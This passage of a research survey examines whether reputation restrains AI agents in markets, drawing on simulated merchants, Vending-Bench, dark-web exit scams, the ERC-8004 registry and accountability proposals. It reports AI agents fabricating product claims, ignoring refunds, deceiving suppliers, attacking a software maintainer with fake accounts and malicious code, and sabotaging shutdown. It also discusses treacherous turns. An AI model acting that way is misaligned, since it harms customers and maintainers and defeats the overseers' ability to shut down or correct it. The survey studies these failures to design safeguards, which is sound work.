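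*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a seller becomes more honest after losing business because of a bad rating. In its market, unlike in TruthMarketTwin, a lower rating reduces sales.

Yang and colleagues simulate a market in which thirty AI merchants compete to sell products from real brand catalogues. Each merchant sees some of its product's true features and its rivals' listings, and can add claims such as "waterproof". An added claim counts as fabricated if the product's full record doesn't support it. In a preliminary test, merchants under competitive pressure fabricated between 63% and 80% of the claims they added, even though their instructions were to list only genuine features.

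The platform in this market can't check sellers' claims. It receives only complaints, a few of which satisfied buyers file by mistake. Yang and colleagues' penalty therefore lowers a seller's rating only for complaints above roughly the level an honest seller would receive. The penalty is steeper for highly rated sellers, because buyers are less likely to question their claims. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, but lost 9% under a flat penalty that counted every complaint.

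To find out whether the penalty changed the merchants' behaviour, Yang and colleagues ran four versions of the market for six rounds each:

- no penalty;
- no penalty, with an occasional neutral note about reviewing one's work;
- the penalty, with the same neutral note;
- the penalty, with a note after a fall in the rating saying that the merchant's last change had hurt its sales and that it should reverse it.

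The penalty barely reduced fabrication when merchants got only the neutral note. They could see their ratings and sales fall, and kept notes from earlier rounds, but generally didn't stop making the false claims. Fabrication fell substantially only when the note told them to reverse their last change. Compared with no penalty and a neutral note, it fell by 57 percentage points in Gemma 3 27B and 62 in Llama 3.3 70B, the two open models. It fell by 17 points in GPT-4.1 mini and 34 in Gemini 2.5 Flash, both of which fabricated less to begin with.

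Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants became honest out of self-interest. But the merchants may have been following the instruction in the "reverse your last change" note, since the neutral note contained no such instruction. Giving the "reverse your last change" note to merchants whose sales hadn't fallen would help separate the two explanations.

These reductions also depended on the note staying in the merchant's context for the rest of the run. When the note appeared only in the round after a fall in ratings, merchants went back to lying once their ratings recovered. A new instance of an agent is in a similar position if nobody tells it what happened to earlier ones.

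An operator could pass the lesson on to merchants, but the wording seems to matter. When merchants were given a standing explanation that unsupported claims lead to complaints and lost sales, fabrication stayed near 50%. With the note about the merchant's own losses, fabrication was between 6% and 31%. These results partly support Hu and colleagues' doubts about punishing AI agents, since the merchants learned little from the penalty alone. But frozen weights did not prevent merchants from changing their behavior when a note recorded the loss and included instructions for responding to it.

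The penalty also protected buyers by reducing low-rated merchants' sales, whether or not those merchants became more honest. These results don't show how merchants behave when they know which round is last, because their instructions were to maximise long-run sales over "several rounds", without a specific number.

### A year of competing vending machines

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, uses a much longer simulation. Its *Vending-Bench 2* puts a model in charge of a simulated vending-machine business for one year and scores it only on its final bank balance. In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other. In game-theory terms, this is a 365-day game with a known horizon.

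The July 2026 contestants were Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, the agents knew that their rivals were AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine. An agent's reputation could therefore come only from what it did during the game.

GPT-5.6 Sol won with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200. (The $11,182 that Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives for Opus 5 is its average from running a machine without competitors.)

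TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) summarises Andon Labs' findings that Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its rivals across all the runs, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. We can't tell which model was least reliable without knowing how many truces each made. The agents also used such deals to keep prices up, so breaking one could benefit customers. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

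Refunds are a clearer measure of how the models treated their customers. Over six runs, Opus 5 paid a total of $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. GPT-5.6 Sol's refunds averaged about $109 per run, or roughly 1.5% of its final balance. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens with no clear penalty. The agents could complain to management about each other, but every complaint got the same automatic reply and nobody intervened.

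These results do not show that conduct worsened because the end was near. The figures for truces and refunds are totals, so they can't show whether conduct changed over the year. If refusing a refund carries no penalty, an agent has the same reason to refuse on day 10 as on day 360. Andon Labs could test for an endgame effect by comparing how often a model pays refunds around day 350 in one-year and two-year games.

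The misconduct reported in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) doesn't look like endgame defection either. These newer models did not collude with each other, but all three deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. The policy suggests that hiding them was a regular practice rather than a last-minute decision.

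The agents' behavior also changed quickly from one model to the next. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 joined fewer price cartels than earlier Claude models and made less money. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

### Small samples, invented money and models that know it is a game

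Most of these experiments had few runs. Lei and colleagues ran each version of their market five times and Karten and colleagues three times, while Andon Labs' September report covers four Arena games. Small samples are a particular problem for studying endgame defection because each run has only one ending. A year-long simulation can produce thousands of messages but only one observation of how a model behaves on the last day.

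The money is also invented. No real customer loses anything, and no operator risks a lawsuit or a closed account. The researchers decide how much cheating earns and costs. Buyers in TruthMarketTwin kept buying from cheats because they had money to spare, whereas cheats in Yang and colleagues' market lost sales. The deception rate in either market depends on such choices as well as on the model.

The models may know that they are in a simulation. Lei and colleagues' instructions told each seller that it was in a marketplace simulation and that its sole objective was to maximise profit. A model might then treat deception as part of the game, as an honest person might bluff at poker. It might also behave better than it would in a real business because it suspects it is being tested. In Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the Cambridge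 AI ethicist Henry Shevlin says models now have a good grasp of their situation, which makes both possibilities more plausible.

How aligned a model appears can depend heavily on the test. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 was its most aligned model to date on an automated behavioural audit, yet in the Arena the model ignored nearly all its customers' refund requests. Opus 5 may treat simulated customers differently from real ones, or the audit may have missed a weakness that appears when a model has to make money, but the Arena results can't show which explanation is right.

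These markets also do not separate how long an agent lasts from how long its account lasts. In TruthMarketTwin, for example, sellers kept their memories from round to round, so the same agent earned a rating and bore its consequences. Replacing each seller every round with a new instance that inherits the account would separate the two.

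## Records from real markets and agent registries

People who sell on eBay risk real money and can leave whenever they like, whereas simulated sellers trade with invented money and may know that they are in a test. If sellers cheat when they have no future business to protect, buyers' complaints should increase shortly before a seller leaves.

### Sellers who leave eBay

Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed individual eBay sellers over time and found that they received more negative feedback just before leaving than their average over their whole time on the site.

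The increase started from a very low level. Buyers in the study rated only 0.3% of sales negatively and 0.4% neutrally (Bhaskar, Linacre and Machin, 2017, *The Economic Functioning of Online Drugs Markets*). Even if the negative share doubled before a seller left, more than 99% of final sales would receive no negative rating.

Complaints can rise before a seller exits even if the seller wasn't cashing in. Suppose a coin dealer decides in March to quit in April and stops taking care over orders. Complaints rise, and then the account goes quiet. Another dealer falls ill in March, posts parcels late, loses customers and gives up in April. The two feedback records look alike, but only the first dealer cheated because the end was near. The complaints contributed to the second dealer's exit.

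Some of Cabral and Hortacsu's other results fit the second dealer's story. After a seller's first negative rating, sales went from growing by 5% a week to shrinking by 8% a week. Over ten weeks at those rates, sales would shrink by 57% instead of growing by 63%. Sellers with worse reputations were also more likely to leave.

A third possibility is that sellers take less care after losing a spotless record because they have less left to protect, even if they don't plan to leave. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and did much less damage to sales.

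eBay sellers don't have to announce that they are leaving or explain why, so researchers can only infer an exit when an account closes or stops trading. A seller who has moved to a new account looks the same as one who has retired. To distinguish sellers who are cashing in on their reputation from those in trouble, we would need to know when each seller decided to leave and whether complaints rose before or after that. Order counts would also help, since a seller who is cashing in wants as many last orders as possible, while one in trouble usually has fewer.

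### Exit scams

The motive is clearer in an exit scam, where a business keeps taking customers' money as usual and then disappears with it. Some of the best records come from drug markets on the dark web, which people reach through anonymity software. Bhaskar and colleagues analysed more than 1.5 million rated drug sales made on five of these markets between 2011 and 2016.

A cheated buyer there can't go to court, so many platforms offer to hold the buyer's payment in escrow until the goods arrive. This stops a seller from taking the money and sending nothing, but it leaves the operators holding a large amount of other people's money.

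Of the 83 platforms listed as closed, 37 ended in a scam by their operators and 24 closed voluntarily. Hackers or the police ended most of the others.

Two of the scams came after rapid growth. When the FBI closed the original Silk Road in October 2013, many of its users moved to Sheep Marketplace, where drug listings nearly doubled in two weeks. The next month, Sheep's operators disappeared with the users' money. On Evolution, monthly drug sales rose from $5.0 million in October 2014 to $12.8 million in February 2015, and in March its operators reportedly ran off with more than $12 million. This fits Gatta and colleagues' model, in which the agents that customers trust with the most business can gain the most by cheating. But growth wasn't necessary, since a platform called Budster ended in a scam after 11 days.

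The ratings on Evolution gave buyers little warning that its operators would take the money, because the ratings described the sellers. Buyers rated 96.9% of its drug sales positively, the highest share on any of the five platforms.

Some operators closed without cheating their users. Black Market Reloaded announced its closure in advance and gave users time to withdraw their money, and Agora let everyone withdraw before it closed in 2015. Agora's operators said they planned to return, so they may still have had a reputation to protect.

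Users didn't punish the remaining dark-web markets for Evolution's scam. The day before Evolution shut down, dark-web markets had nearly 42,000 drug listings in total, almost half of them on Evolution. Five weeks later, the other markets had 43,622. Because operators are anonymous, nobody can tell from these figures whether the people behind one scam went on to run another market.

### What an exit costs, and whether ratings predict it

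Honest sellers also lost their reputations when Evolution collapsed, which gives a rare measure of the value of a reputation. *Dealing with Uncertainty* (2021) followed Evolution sellers who opened accounts elsewhere. Before the scam, their most common rating was 99.5 or above, in the top half of all sellers. In the following month, it was between 93 and 93.5, in the bottom 15%. Their estimated sales also fell, while those of sellers already on Agora kept growing as before.

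The fall in sales is a rough estimate of what a whitewasher would lose by starting again. It may be too high, because these sellers had also lost contact with customers and may have lost money in escrow. Still, it suggests that newcomers in these markets face something like Friedman and Resnick's dues, even though no rule requires them.

Bhaskar and colleagues report that buyers sometimes paid before delivery, particularly when the seller had a good reputation. A trusted seller could therefore take a final batch of payments and send nothing, an opportunity that newcomers may lack.

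In *Does Online Anonymous Market Vendor Reputation Matter?*, Cuevas and Christin (2024) tested whether ratings can be used to tell which sellers are about to leave. They studied eight anonymous markets between 2011 and 2023 and dated each seller's exit to the week of the last recorded sale. They counted sellers who were still trading in a market's last two weeks as having stayed to the end.

Over the long run, sellers with higher ratings were less likely to leave. In seven of the eight markets, a one-point higher average rating on a five-point scale went with a 33% to 64% lower rate of leaving. In five markets, sellers whose name also appeared on another platform were 32% to 41% less likely to leave at any given time. These sellers may have had more to lose by damaging their name, or successful sellers may be more likely to expand to a second platform.

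But low ratings did not reliably predict which sellers would leave soon. In most of the markets, the fifth of sellers with the lowest ratings left only slightly sooner than a random group. A statistical model that also used sales and listings better predicted who would stop trading, but the data don't show whether a seller stopped because of a scam, a retirement, an arrest or a change of name. A buyer choosing our translation agent on its last night would have even less warning, because its ratings are very good.

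### How ERC-8004 records an agent

ERC-8004 is a standard for publicly registering and rating AI agents on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single company controls. It launched on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes its design and examines its first months of use.

Anyone can create an identity by sending a transaction to the identity registry, which issues a token with the next free number. The token belongs to a wallet, an address controlled by whoever has its secret key. The token can link to a file that describes the agent and lists its services, but the owner may leave the link blank.

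The owner can transfer the token to another wallet, and the new owner gets the agent's ratings too because they stay with its number. This resembles the trade in names that Kreps and Tadelis described, except that everyone can see the transfer on the ledger. In Tadelis's models, that trade can collapse when transfers are visible. An owner who wants to hide a sale could instead hand over the wallet's secret key, so that no transfer appears on the ledger. The owner could also keep the token and put a different model behind the same web address.

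A rating contains the agent's number, the reviewer's address, a score and up to two tags for what the score measures, such as uptime. It can also link to a file with proof of payment or task details, but the registry doesn't require this. Any address can rate an agent except those of its owner and authorised operators, so an owner can still rate their own agent from a second wallet. Reviewers can revoke a rating, but it remains visible as revoked.

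The scores have no common scale. Reviewers have used them for marks out of 5, marks out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars. A simple average of such numbers means little, and one extreme score can change it completely. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9, and a single score of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. The standard warns against averaging everyone's ratings and leaves users to choose which reviewers to count. When Xiong and colleagues studied the standard, the systems meant to help users choose didn't exist yet.

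### What the registry contained

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered identities | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a description | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid description and at least one listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
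| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings if flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Typical cost of leaving a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of the identities were placeholders. Owners who didn't add a description on the first day rarely added one later. Even the small shares in the third row may overstate the number of working agents, because a listed service isn't necessarily running.

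On Ethereum, 446 transactions created nearly half of all the identities, and 1% of wallets held 58.5% of them. Such concentration doesn't always mean one operator controlled thousands of agents. For example, one account on Base, linked to a platform called Nookplot, received 6,975 identities and passed 6,909 of them on to separate addresses.

Unused identities could still help a cheat. An operator could register a thousand accounts today and leave them idle for a year. A marketplace that trusts older accounts more would then trust these more than new ones.

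A bad record on one blockchain also doesn't necessarily follow an agent to another. Owners can list an agent's identities on other blockchains, but nobody checks the list. Xiong and colleagues found no significant correlation between the scores that agents registered on more than one blockchain had on each.

### How the coordinated ratings came to light

A new wallet can't pay transaction fees until somebody sends it some of the blockchain's own currency. Xiong and colleagues looked up who first sent money to each reviewer, then who first sent money to that sender, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose trails led back to the same wallet.

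A shared source of money doesn't prove coordination, since one company might fund wallets for many independent users. The researchers left out funding by smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) to reduce this problem. The reviewers' behaviour also looked automated. In the largest groups, they rated many agents one after another and reused the same scores and tags. The 76 reviewers on BNB Smart Chain left an average of 387 ratings each, and one reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times. The exact percentages are uncertain, but it is hard to believe that most of these ratings came from independent customers.

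Removing the flagged reviewers' ratings lowered the typical score by 11 points among Ethereum agents that also had other ratings, but raised it by 9 points on BNB Smart Chain. This suggests that the flagged reviewers weren't all trying to make agents look good. Some may have wanted to create the appearance of activity, or may have been testing software.

Little evidence connected the ratings to real transactions. At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain came with no proof of payment and no link to a task. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers had never sent a payment of the type that agents there normally use, so they probably hadn't bought anything from the agents they rated.

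Fake reviews cost much more on the drug market Nemesis, where reviewers had to buy something first, than on ERC-8004. Cuevas and Christin calculated that lowering one large Nemesis seller's average rating by a point would take about 250 one-star reviews and cost roughly $2,300. On ERC-8004, one rating was typically enough to lift an agent's average above 90 out of 100, and it cost less than six cents on any of the three blockchains.

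The agents also had little income that a good reputation could protect. Where Xiong and colleagues could match payments on Base to a single agent, the typical agent had received $0.70 in total, and the average was $16.74. That is too little trade to show yet whether the prospect of losing customers restrains an agent.

The registry has grown since. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, since updated) counts 530,266 registrations on 16 blockchains up to 1 September 2026. It also counts 432,913 payments on Base through x402, a system that lets software pay for online services, but describes the amount of trade as limited.

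These totals don't measure how many agents were working, how many people ran them or how many customers they served. One operator can register many identities and send payments between its own wallets. The rise from the 173,473 registrations in the May data also overstates the growth, because the later count covers 13 more blockchains.

### Two incidents in software projects

Volunteers who maintain public software projects have already dealt with AI agents whose operators they couldn't identify. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to Matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, rejected it, and the agent published a blog post attacking him. Shambaugh described the episode in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

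The agent had used the same name for the code and the attack, so anyone could connect the two. But its operator was anonymous, so although the platform hosting the account could close it, Shambaugh had no named person to hold responsible. Companies that supplied the agent's model or server might have been able to identify a customer from their records. Even then, somebody would have had to establish whether the operator had ordered the post or only set up the agent and left it running. A bad reputation could deter this operator only if they valued the agent's account or feared being identified.

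In the second incident, people knew who was responsible, but not from the online accounts involved. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity test in July 2026. During the test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. The institute described the incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, and said that no harm resulted.

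The institute could be held responsible for how it ran the test, which gave the model internet access while its cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic, which called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", could be held responsible for how it had trained the model. But a maintainer looking only at the accounts would have seen what appeared to be several people agreeing with each other. Giving each account a bad rating would have achieved little, since the model could abandon them all without losing anything.

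The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often. It may not have believed what it was told, but the result counts against the idea that models mistreat people only when they think those people are simulated.

Neither incident looks like endgame defection. MJ Rathbun was responding to a rejection, and nothing in the institute's account suggests that Claude Mythos 5 attacked because its session was about to end.

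### Following an agent to its shutdown

No public dataset appears to follow deployed AI agents up to a shutdown that they or their operators knew about in advance. The ERC-8004 records can't easily fill this gap. They show when somebody registered, transferred or updated an identity, but Xiong and colleagues list no event that marks an agent's retirement. They also checked each agent's description only once, at the end of their study, so they couldn't tell when a service had stopped working.

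Model retirements offer one way to collect the missing data. AI developers often announce months ahead when they will withdraw an old model. A researcher could compare the last jobs of agents running on that model with their earlier jobs, and with jobs done in the same weeks by agents whose models were not being retired. The researcher would need to check the work directly, because customers may not rate a job if the seller is about to close. Many operators would also move the same account to a newer model, so the study would need some accounts that were closing permanently.

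Such a study could use an operator's logs to find exactly when the agent learned of the shutdown, whereas nobody knows when an eBay seller first thought of leaving. If the agent's work got worse only after it learned this, while the work of similar agents didn't, the approaching shutdown would be the likely cause.

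## Proposals for lasting identity and accountability, set against the evidence

Reputation can fail to restrain an AI agent when the agent has reached its last round, when the instance that did the work has ended, when somebody has forked the agent, or when its operator has returned under a new name. Most proposed remedies help with only one or two of these failures. For example, verifying the operator's identity makes it harder to return under a new name, but gives an operator who is leaving the business little reason to have the last translation checked.

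| Failure | Remedy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Last round: no later business to lose | Hold money until someone has checked the work, and limit in advance what the agent can do | Simple theory and some support from simulated markets, but no known test on a working agent's last order |
| Ended instance: the wrongdoer no longer exists | Make a lasting person or company answer for it | Long experience with human firms, little with agents |
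| Fork: several copies draw on one record | Divide the parent's permissions among the copies | Proofs and software tests for permissions, none for reputations |
| New name: the bad record stays behind | Tie accounts to a verified person, or make new names expensive | Well-developed theory and some data from human sellers, but no trial with agents |

### The new name: finding someone who can answer for the agent

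Chan and colleagues describe three records that a marketplace could ask for: an identity binding, a certificate and an agent ID.

An identity binding links an agent, or one of its actions, to a human or a company. Someone verifies the identity of that person or company and records the link, much as a vehicle registry does for number plates. Banks already have to identify their customers, and many websites require a login, but Chan and colleagues point out that agents dealing directly with each other have nothing comparable. A trusted intermediary could withhold the name from the buyer and release it only when necessary, for example in a lawsuit, or could confirm only that a real person is responsible. Chan and colleagues leave open who may ask for the name and on what grounds.

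They also give no procedure for ending a binding, which matters when an agent is about to shut down. An operator that sells an agent needs a way to end its responsibility for the agent's future work. But if the operator could also erase the link to past orders, it could escape responsibility for the last order.

A certificate contains claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use or how much human oversight it has. The operator, the developer or an outside auditor may make these claims. A buyer needs to be able to check that the claims are true and that the certificate belongs to the agent it is dealing with. Issuers should be able to revoke certificates, but Chan and colleagues leave open when. They note that a claim about future behaviour may become outdated as an agent keeps running. A planned shutdown might be another reason to revoke a certificate, because tests on an agent that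 expected more work may not predict what it does when it expects none.

Certification has failed before. Chan and colleagues recount that TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often did so without checking them. A 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman found that the websites TRUSTe certified were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

An agent ID is a unique identifier for one instance, to which others can attach certificates and an identity binding. A buyer could ask for it before dealing with the agent, and an investigator could use it to trace sub-agents back to the agent that created them. Ordinary login tokens can't do this across services. Chan and colleagues warn that someone could steal an ID, but don't explain how to cancel it. Our translation agent's instance ends tonight, so its ID would be a poor place to keep ratings, but it would be more useful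 for finding the operator next month.

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a system for China that links agents to people's identities and divides the information between two state bodies. The police ministry can connect a reference number to a person's true identity, and the other body can connect the same number to the agent, so neither alone can link the person to the agent. Sub-agents that use the same tool server as their parent inherit the parent's link. Dividing the information protects people against a leak from one office, but less against a government that can order both to cooperate.

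Binding is voluntary under current Chinese law, and in this design, someone who never links an agent is not responsible for it. The operators most likely to cheat therefore have the most reason not to link their agents. Friedman and Resnick's model suggests that buyers could counter this by refusing to trust unlinked agents, but that would work only if an operator couldn't easily get a second identity.

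### The same name with a different agent behind it

An operator with a verified identity can still keep its account and quietly replace the model. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) tries to prevent this by making the agent's program part of its identity. It also uses a biometric check on the user and proof that nobody has tampered with the agent's configuration. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how such an ID can keep track of an agent that changes over time.

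The proposed ID is a hash, a short string that is computed from data and changes if anyone alters the data. The data include the program and the user's verified identity, and can also include the model weights, prompt template and tool permissions. When the operator updates the agent, the system computes a new hash from the old one, a summary of the update and a signature. This links the versions in a chain that nobody can rewrite undetected. If an operator with a bad review says it has since replaced the model, a buyer can check whether and when it did.

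In Zhang and colleagues' design, an agent proves at startup that it has loaded the registered program and configuration. It then logs its behaviour and periodically produces further evidence from the log. A dispute can trigger a more detailed proof. The design uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone verify a statement without seeing the private data behind it. In the prototype, producing a proof took about 39 to 48 seconds, whether it covered one step or 32, and checking it took about 70 milliseconds. When the data in the last step grew from 1 KB to 16 KB, which is several pages of text, producing the proof took up to 190 seconds. That delay could be acceptable for a disputed contract, but Zhang and colleagues think proving every step of a model's reasoning would take too much computation.

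These proofs make ratings more informative but do less to improve the agent's incentives. The configuration includes the prompt template but not everything the agent reads while it works, so an agent with a verified configuration could still find a note about a shutdown that night and skip the check. An operator that rents a model through another company's servers also can't hash the weights, so that company would have to vouch for them.

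Even when a marketplace knows that an agent has been updated, it must decide how much of the old rating the new version should keep. A rating is evidence about how the configuration that earned it will behave. Cooperation in Affonso's games varied so much between versions of a model that a single upgrade can make past ratings a poor guide. Ratings also give the operator a reputation to lose, and the operator shouldn't be able to escape a bad review by installing an update. A marketplace could therefore show the new version's ratings separately and keep the old ones on the operator's record. It is unclear how quickly the old ratings should count for less in predicting the agent's behavior.

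### The fork: what copies should inherit

Zhu and Wang (2026) show in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* why a marketplace or company can't safely judge copies one at a time. Suppose an agent is allowed to spend up to 100 units and run one job at a time. It produces two copies, and each passes inspection because it stays within the parent's limits. Together, the copies can spend 200 units and run two jobs at once.

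Under Zhu and Wang's rules, the parent loses its authority at the moment the copies receive theirs, and the copies share whatever the parent had left to spend. If only one agent may hold a certain permission, at most one copy gets it. Cancelling an ancestor's authority also cancels what its descendants inherited, even if some are offline. An operator can restore an old version, but it counts as a new generation and doesn't get back any money the agent has spent since.

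Zhu and Wang prove that these rules keep a population of copies within its original limits, provided every protected action passes through a checkpoint the agents can't control. Their software made the correct decision in all 32 test scenarios, each run in two ways.

*L3M* (2026) describes a system for running agents in which a fork inherits the conversation so far, with permissions no wider than the original's. This limits each fork but doesn't by itself limit what several forks can do together. Retiring an agent also retires all its descendants, but the agent's memory remains until someone removes it in a separate step. Keeping the memory is useful for disputes because the evidence can outlast the agent.

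Both systems deal with permissions, but a reputation is only partly like a permission. If a careful translator forks into ten copies, all ten are probably careful, so it makes no sense to give each a tenth of the rating. A marketplace can instead divide the amount of work that the rating lets the agent take on before anyone reviews it. If all copies had to share the cap on unreviewed orders suggested earlier, forking would not increase what they could gain by cheating together.

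Bad reviews should probably count against every copy that shares the configuration, for the same reason good ones count in every copy's favour. Otherwise an operator could let one copy cheat and keep using the other nine. It could also restore a copy saved before the offence, with no memory of cheating. Restoring the copy shouldn't restore the old rating, by analogy with Zhu and Wang's rule about spent money.

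The marketplace also needs a record of which agent came from which. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* points out that copying an agent's folder to two servers leaves both copies with the same identifier. The paper treats an independently governed fork as a new agent with its own identity. If a marketplace did the same without recording the fork's parent, forking would be an easy way to shed a bad reputation.

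### The ended instance: the A-corp

Arbel and colleagues open with an example in which the wrongdoer may no longer exist. A homeowner lets an AI assistant speed up their internet. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents built on other models, and together they end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents have shut down and nobody claims the one that approved the connection.

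Thin identity would let investigators trace an agent to the responsible human. But the homeowner knew almost nothing about what the agents were doing, and the threat of a penalty would probably not have stopped them. Arbel and colleagues compare relying on thin identity alone to a legal system that could punish Walmart for an employee's violence but could never punish the employee. They therefore also want thick identity, so that the agent itself can be penalized.

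Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. It could own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. A public registry would list its owners and the cryptographic keys of the agents allowed to act for it. The AI manager with the main key could give other agents limited permissions, such as making purchases of up to $100 or acting until a certain date. A customer's software would check each signature against the registry in a fraction of a second. Any act signed with a valid key would count as the company's own, so the company couldn't blame a sub-agent. Victims could sue the company, and investigators could trace the act to its owners.

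Thick identity is supposed to emerge from the A-corp's shared assets. An AI needs money and computing power to pursue its goals, so a manager has reason to share control only with AIs that share its goals. Suppose the manager's task is to book a flight to Istanbul, and another copy of the same model has instructions to book one to Copenhagen. The manager might let that copy research taxis, but not spend freely. Even a copy with an identically worded task is a risky partner if it aims only for its own success. A-corps whose managers misjudge this will lose money and fail. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave like single agents with consistent goals, and therefore to avoid fines.

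This spares a court from having to work out how many agents there are or which of them share goals. But it depends on AI managers having goals that last beyond the current task and responding to the prospect of losing money. The simulated merchants in Yang and colleagues' study barely responded to lost sales until they received a note with instructions. A court could repeatedly fine an A-corp run by such models without making it more careful, although the fines would eventually put it out of business.

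Arbel and colleagues also cite experiments by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models care about their copies. But that message also made the shutdown sound more serious, which could explain the increase. Resisting shutdown is also different from doing careful work so that a successor inherits a good reputation.

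A short-lived instance doesn't need such concern if its manager has it. An A-corp selling translations could start a new instance for each contract, with permission to handle only that contract. The instance would have nothing to lose, but the manager could read its logs and reject the work if the instance had skipped the check. The manager could catch this much more easily than a buyer who doesn't speak the language.

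### An A-corp that is about to close

Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that an AI might behave well only until it is powerful enough not to, which AI safety researchers call a treacherous turn, and that A-corps could make this worse by giving such an AI money. They reply that A-corps would acquire resources where courts can see and confiscate them, and that an AI with a lawful way to pursue its goals gains less by going rogue. Other A-corps that benefit from trade would also have reason to help stop a rogue AI. Arbel and colleagues don't claim that this solves the whole problem.

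The first two replies depend on the A-corp continuing to exist. A court can confiscate only the assets the company still holds, and the prospect of lawful income deters an AI only if it expects to receive that income. Both conditions can fail when the company is about to dissolve. Arbel and colleagues mention in a footnote that an owner who dislikes how an AI uses the assets might withdraw them all and dissolve the company.

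Suppose an A-corp has $10,000 and will dissolve tonight. Skipping the check on its last translation saves $5, but there is a 1% chance that a mistake will later cost the buyer $2,000. If the money stays in the company until buyers have had time to claim, skipping the check has an expected cost of $20, which is more than it saves. If the owner withdraws the $10,000 tonight and nobody can recover it, skipping the check costs the owner nothing. An A-corp therefore has an incentive to defect just before it closes, unless the law keeps its assets available for claims afterward.

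Ordinary company law partly does this. Delaware normally lets people sue a dissolved corporation for three years. Arbel and colleagues note that courts can make owners pay personally if a company had too little capital or served to hide fraud, and that the law can undo transfers meant to keep money from creditors. These rules give the owner a reason to have the last order checked, but they may not give the AI manager one, because any later penalty will come out of money the manager no longer controls.

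Worse, if the manager has its own goals and learns that the company will close tomorrow, it has a reason to spend the money on those goals tonight. Arbel and colleagues predict a similar rush when two AIs with conflicting goals both control the same assets. An owner could prevent this by replacing the manager's full control with narrow permissions before announcing the closure.

An owner who could sell the A-corp as a going concern would have another reason to protect its name. But the public registry would have to show changes of ownership, and in Tadelis's models, the market for names can collapse when customers see names change hands.

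### The last round: remedies that don't need a future

A market can also deter cheating on the last order by holding money that the seller has already earned or deposited. Suppose cheating gains the seller an amount g, someone else holds an amount H of the seller's money, and q is the chance that the buyer proves the fault before the seller gets it back. Cheating doesn't pay if

q · H ≥ g.

The condition doesn't include the continuation probability δ, so it is the same for a seller with a thousand orders ahead and for one that closes tonight.

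The simplest way to hold money is to delay payment. If the translation costs $100 and skipping the check saves $5, holding the whole fee is enough when the buyer has at least a 5% chance of discovering and proving the fault in time. But a mistake in a contract may go unnoticed until a lawsuit years later. If there is only a 1% chance of finding it within a month, the seller would need $500 at risk, made up of the fee and a $400 deposit. A longer holding period would raise the chance of discovery, but honest sellers would wait longer for their money.

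Delayed payment also tempts the buyer, who could complain falsely and keep the fee. Escrow addresses this by having a third party hold the money. Gatta and colleagues describe ERC-8183, a blockchain standard proposed in February 2026. The client pays into escrow, the agent submits its work, and an evaluator decides whether to pay the agent or refund the client. Someone still has to pay the evaluator to look closely enough to notice a skipped check. Whoever holds the money may also defect in an endgame, as the operators of the 37 dark-web platforms did when they ran off with their users' money.

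A deposit can cover losses larger than the fee, but it has to stay locked after the agent shuts down. By the earlier estimate, an agent on its last order must deposit about 66% of the order's value, but this assumes that a cheat always loses the deposit. If the market proves only half of all offences, the required deposit rises to about 136% by the same calculation. Few small operators could afford that, which is a reason to spend on detection before raising deposits.

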